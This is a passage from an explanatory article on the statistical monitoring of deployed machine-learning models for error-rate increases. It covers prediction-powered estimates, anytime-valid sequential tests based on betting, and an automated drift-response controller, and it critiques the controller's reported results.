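*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines this reweighting with a prediction of each label:

Z = μ + (Y − m(X)) / r(X).

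Here m(X) is the predicted value for the selected case, μ is the average prediction over all cases, Y is the true value, and r(X) is how much more likely the case was to be selected than under uniform sampling. Better predictions make Z vary less, but poor predictions don't bias it.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to monitor a model over time. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies artificial labels for many cases, and a few true labels are used to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the artificial labels imply an error rate of 8%, both overall and on 200 cases that also have true labels. If the true error rate on those 200 is 14%, the method adds the 6-point difference to the overall estimate, which becomes 14%. Under pure concept drift, all the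 evidence of decline comes from this correction.

### Tests that allow constant checking

The 738-label calculation is for a single audit planned in advance. Recalculating the error rate after every new label raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeating a drift test does. In a simulation from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), an ordinary bound meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time stayed within that limit when checked once but soon exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

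Their own test has three steps.

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower bound on the current error rate that holds at all times at once with high probability.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. This holds no matter how often the owner checks, even if the labels arrive late.

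Betting gives an intuition for how such a guarantee is possible, and one of the bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use comes from it. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate τ is 10%. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on errors, so that after each label the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(ℓ − τ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the stake. With λ = 2, an error multiplies the money by 2.8 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. Reaching twenty dollars is therefore good evidence that the error rate is above 10%, whenever it happens.

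At an error rate of 25%, the gambler would typically reach twenty dollars after about 33 labels. At 15%, the gambler would need a smaller stake, because with λ = 2 the money would shrink over time, and reaching twenty dollars would take about 250 labels. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also bases its monitor on betting.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the corruptions they applied, only shifting the digit within the picture consistently did enough harm to set off the alarm, though it arguably looks the mildest to a human. In another test, on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set it off. This selectivity is more dependable than an uncertainty alarm's because it comes from observed errors.

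When the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since deployment, which can hide a late decline. If a model's error rate is 10% for 10,000 labelled cases and then rises to 20%, the average passes 15% only after another 10,000 cases. Starting a new test at regular intervals solves this, but the guarantee is then about the average time between false alarms.

Cao shows how unlabelled data can speed up such a test. If the owner can label only one case in a hundred, a change just after a label may go unnoticed for 99 cases. In Cao's method, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but the alarm depends only on the labels. This shortens the delay when a harmful change also shifts the inputs. Cao proves that no method can avoid the wait when only the outcomes change. The method can also become expensive, because a harmless input shift may trigger labelling of nearly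 every case.

### A controller that acts on both signals

After an alarm, the owner still has to decide what to do. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) automates that decision with a program called Drift2Act, which does the following at each step:

1. Measure changes in the model's internal representation of the inputs, in its average entropy and, where labels exist, in its calibration.
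2. Estimate from these how probable each type of drift is.
3. Draw a uniform random sample of recent cases whose labels can be available by now. The drift signals affect how many cases it draws but not which ones.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate from the sample.
5. If the bound is at most 20%, continue, possibly with a cheap repair such as recalibration. If it is higher, hand cases to people and schedule retraining or a return to an earlier version of the model.

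Uncertainty is useful for deciding when to check the model and what to repair, but the decision to keep it running depends on labels from a random sample. Because the sample is random, the bound calculated from it is valid even under pure concept drift.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on tissue slides from several hospitals, pictures in different styles (DomainNet), and photographs with artificial drift, some of it in the labels. Each label arrived 50 steps late. A violation is a step at which the error rate exceeds 20%. Retraining costs 12 arbitrary units and a label costs 0.05.

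| Strategy | Cost, slides | Violations, slides | Recovery time, slides | Violations, DomainNet | Violations, artificial drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 63 | 52 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 6 | 4 |
| Scheduled retraining | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 14 | 10 |
| Withholding uncertain predictions | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 27 | 19 |
| Controller without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 11 | 8 |
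| Full controller | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 1 | 0 |

The full controller had the fewest violations on all three, at about half the cost of constant adaptation. The comparison with the controller without the bound is the most relevant here because it suggests that checking random labels prevented violations that the unlabelled signals missed. But violations are measured only on the cases the model decides itself, so handing cases to people can also lower the number.

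The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the error rate is back within the limit. A recovery time of 62 steps should therefore mean at least 62 violations, but the table lists none. The two columns must use different units or different measures of error, so the results are weak evidence for the size of the benefit.

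The bound also needs many labels, because it has to hold at every step and for every sample size. By the published formula, 738 labels give a margin of about 11 percentage points at the first step and more than 14 at the thousandth. To stay under the 20% limit at the thousandth step, the model could be wrong on no more than about 5% of the sample. The full controller's entire cost on the slides would cover only 492 labels, so either it reused labels many times or the total omits some of them.

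A long label delay weakens the protection further. The program can sample only cases whose labels have had time to arrive, so its bound describes the model's performance one label delay ago (50 steps in the experiments). If a bank had to wait a year to confirm its predictions, the bound would cover only the model's performance on last year's loans, and the model could have been failing for months before the sample showed it.
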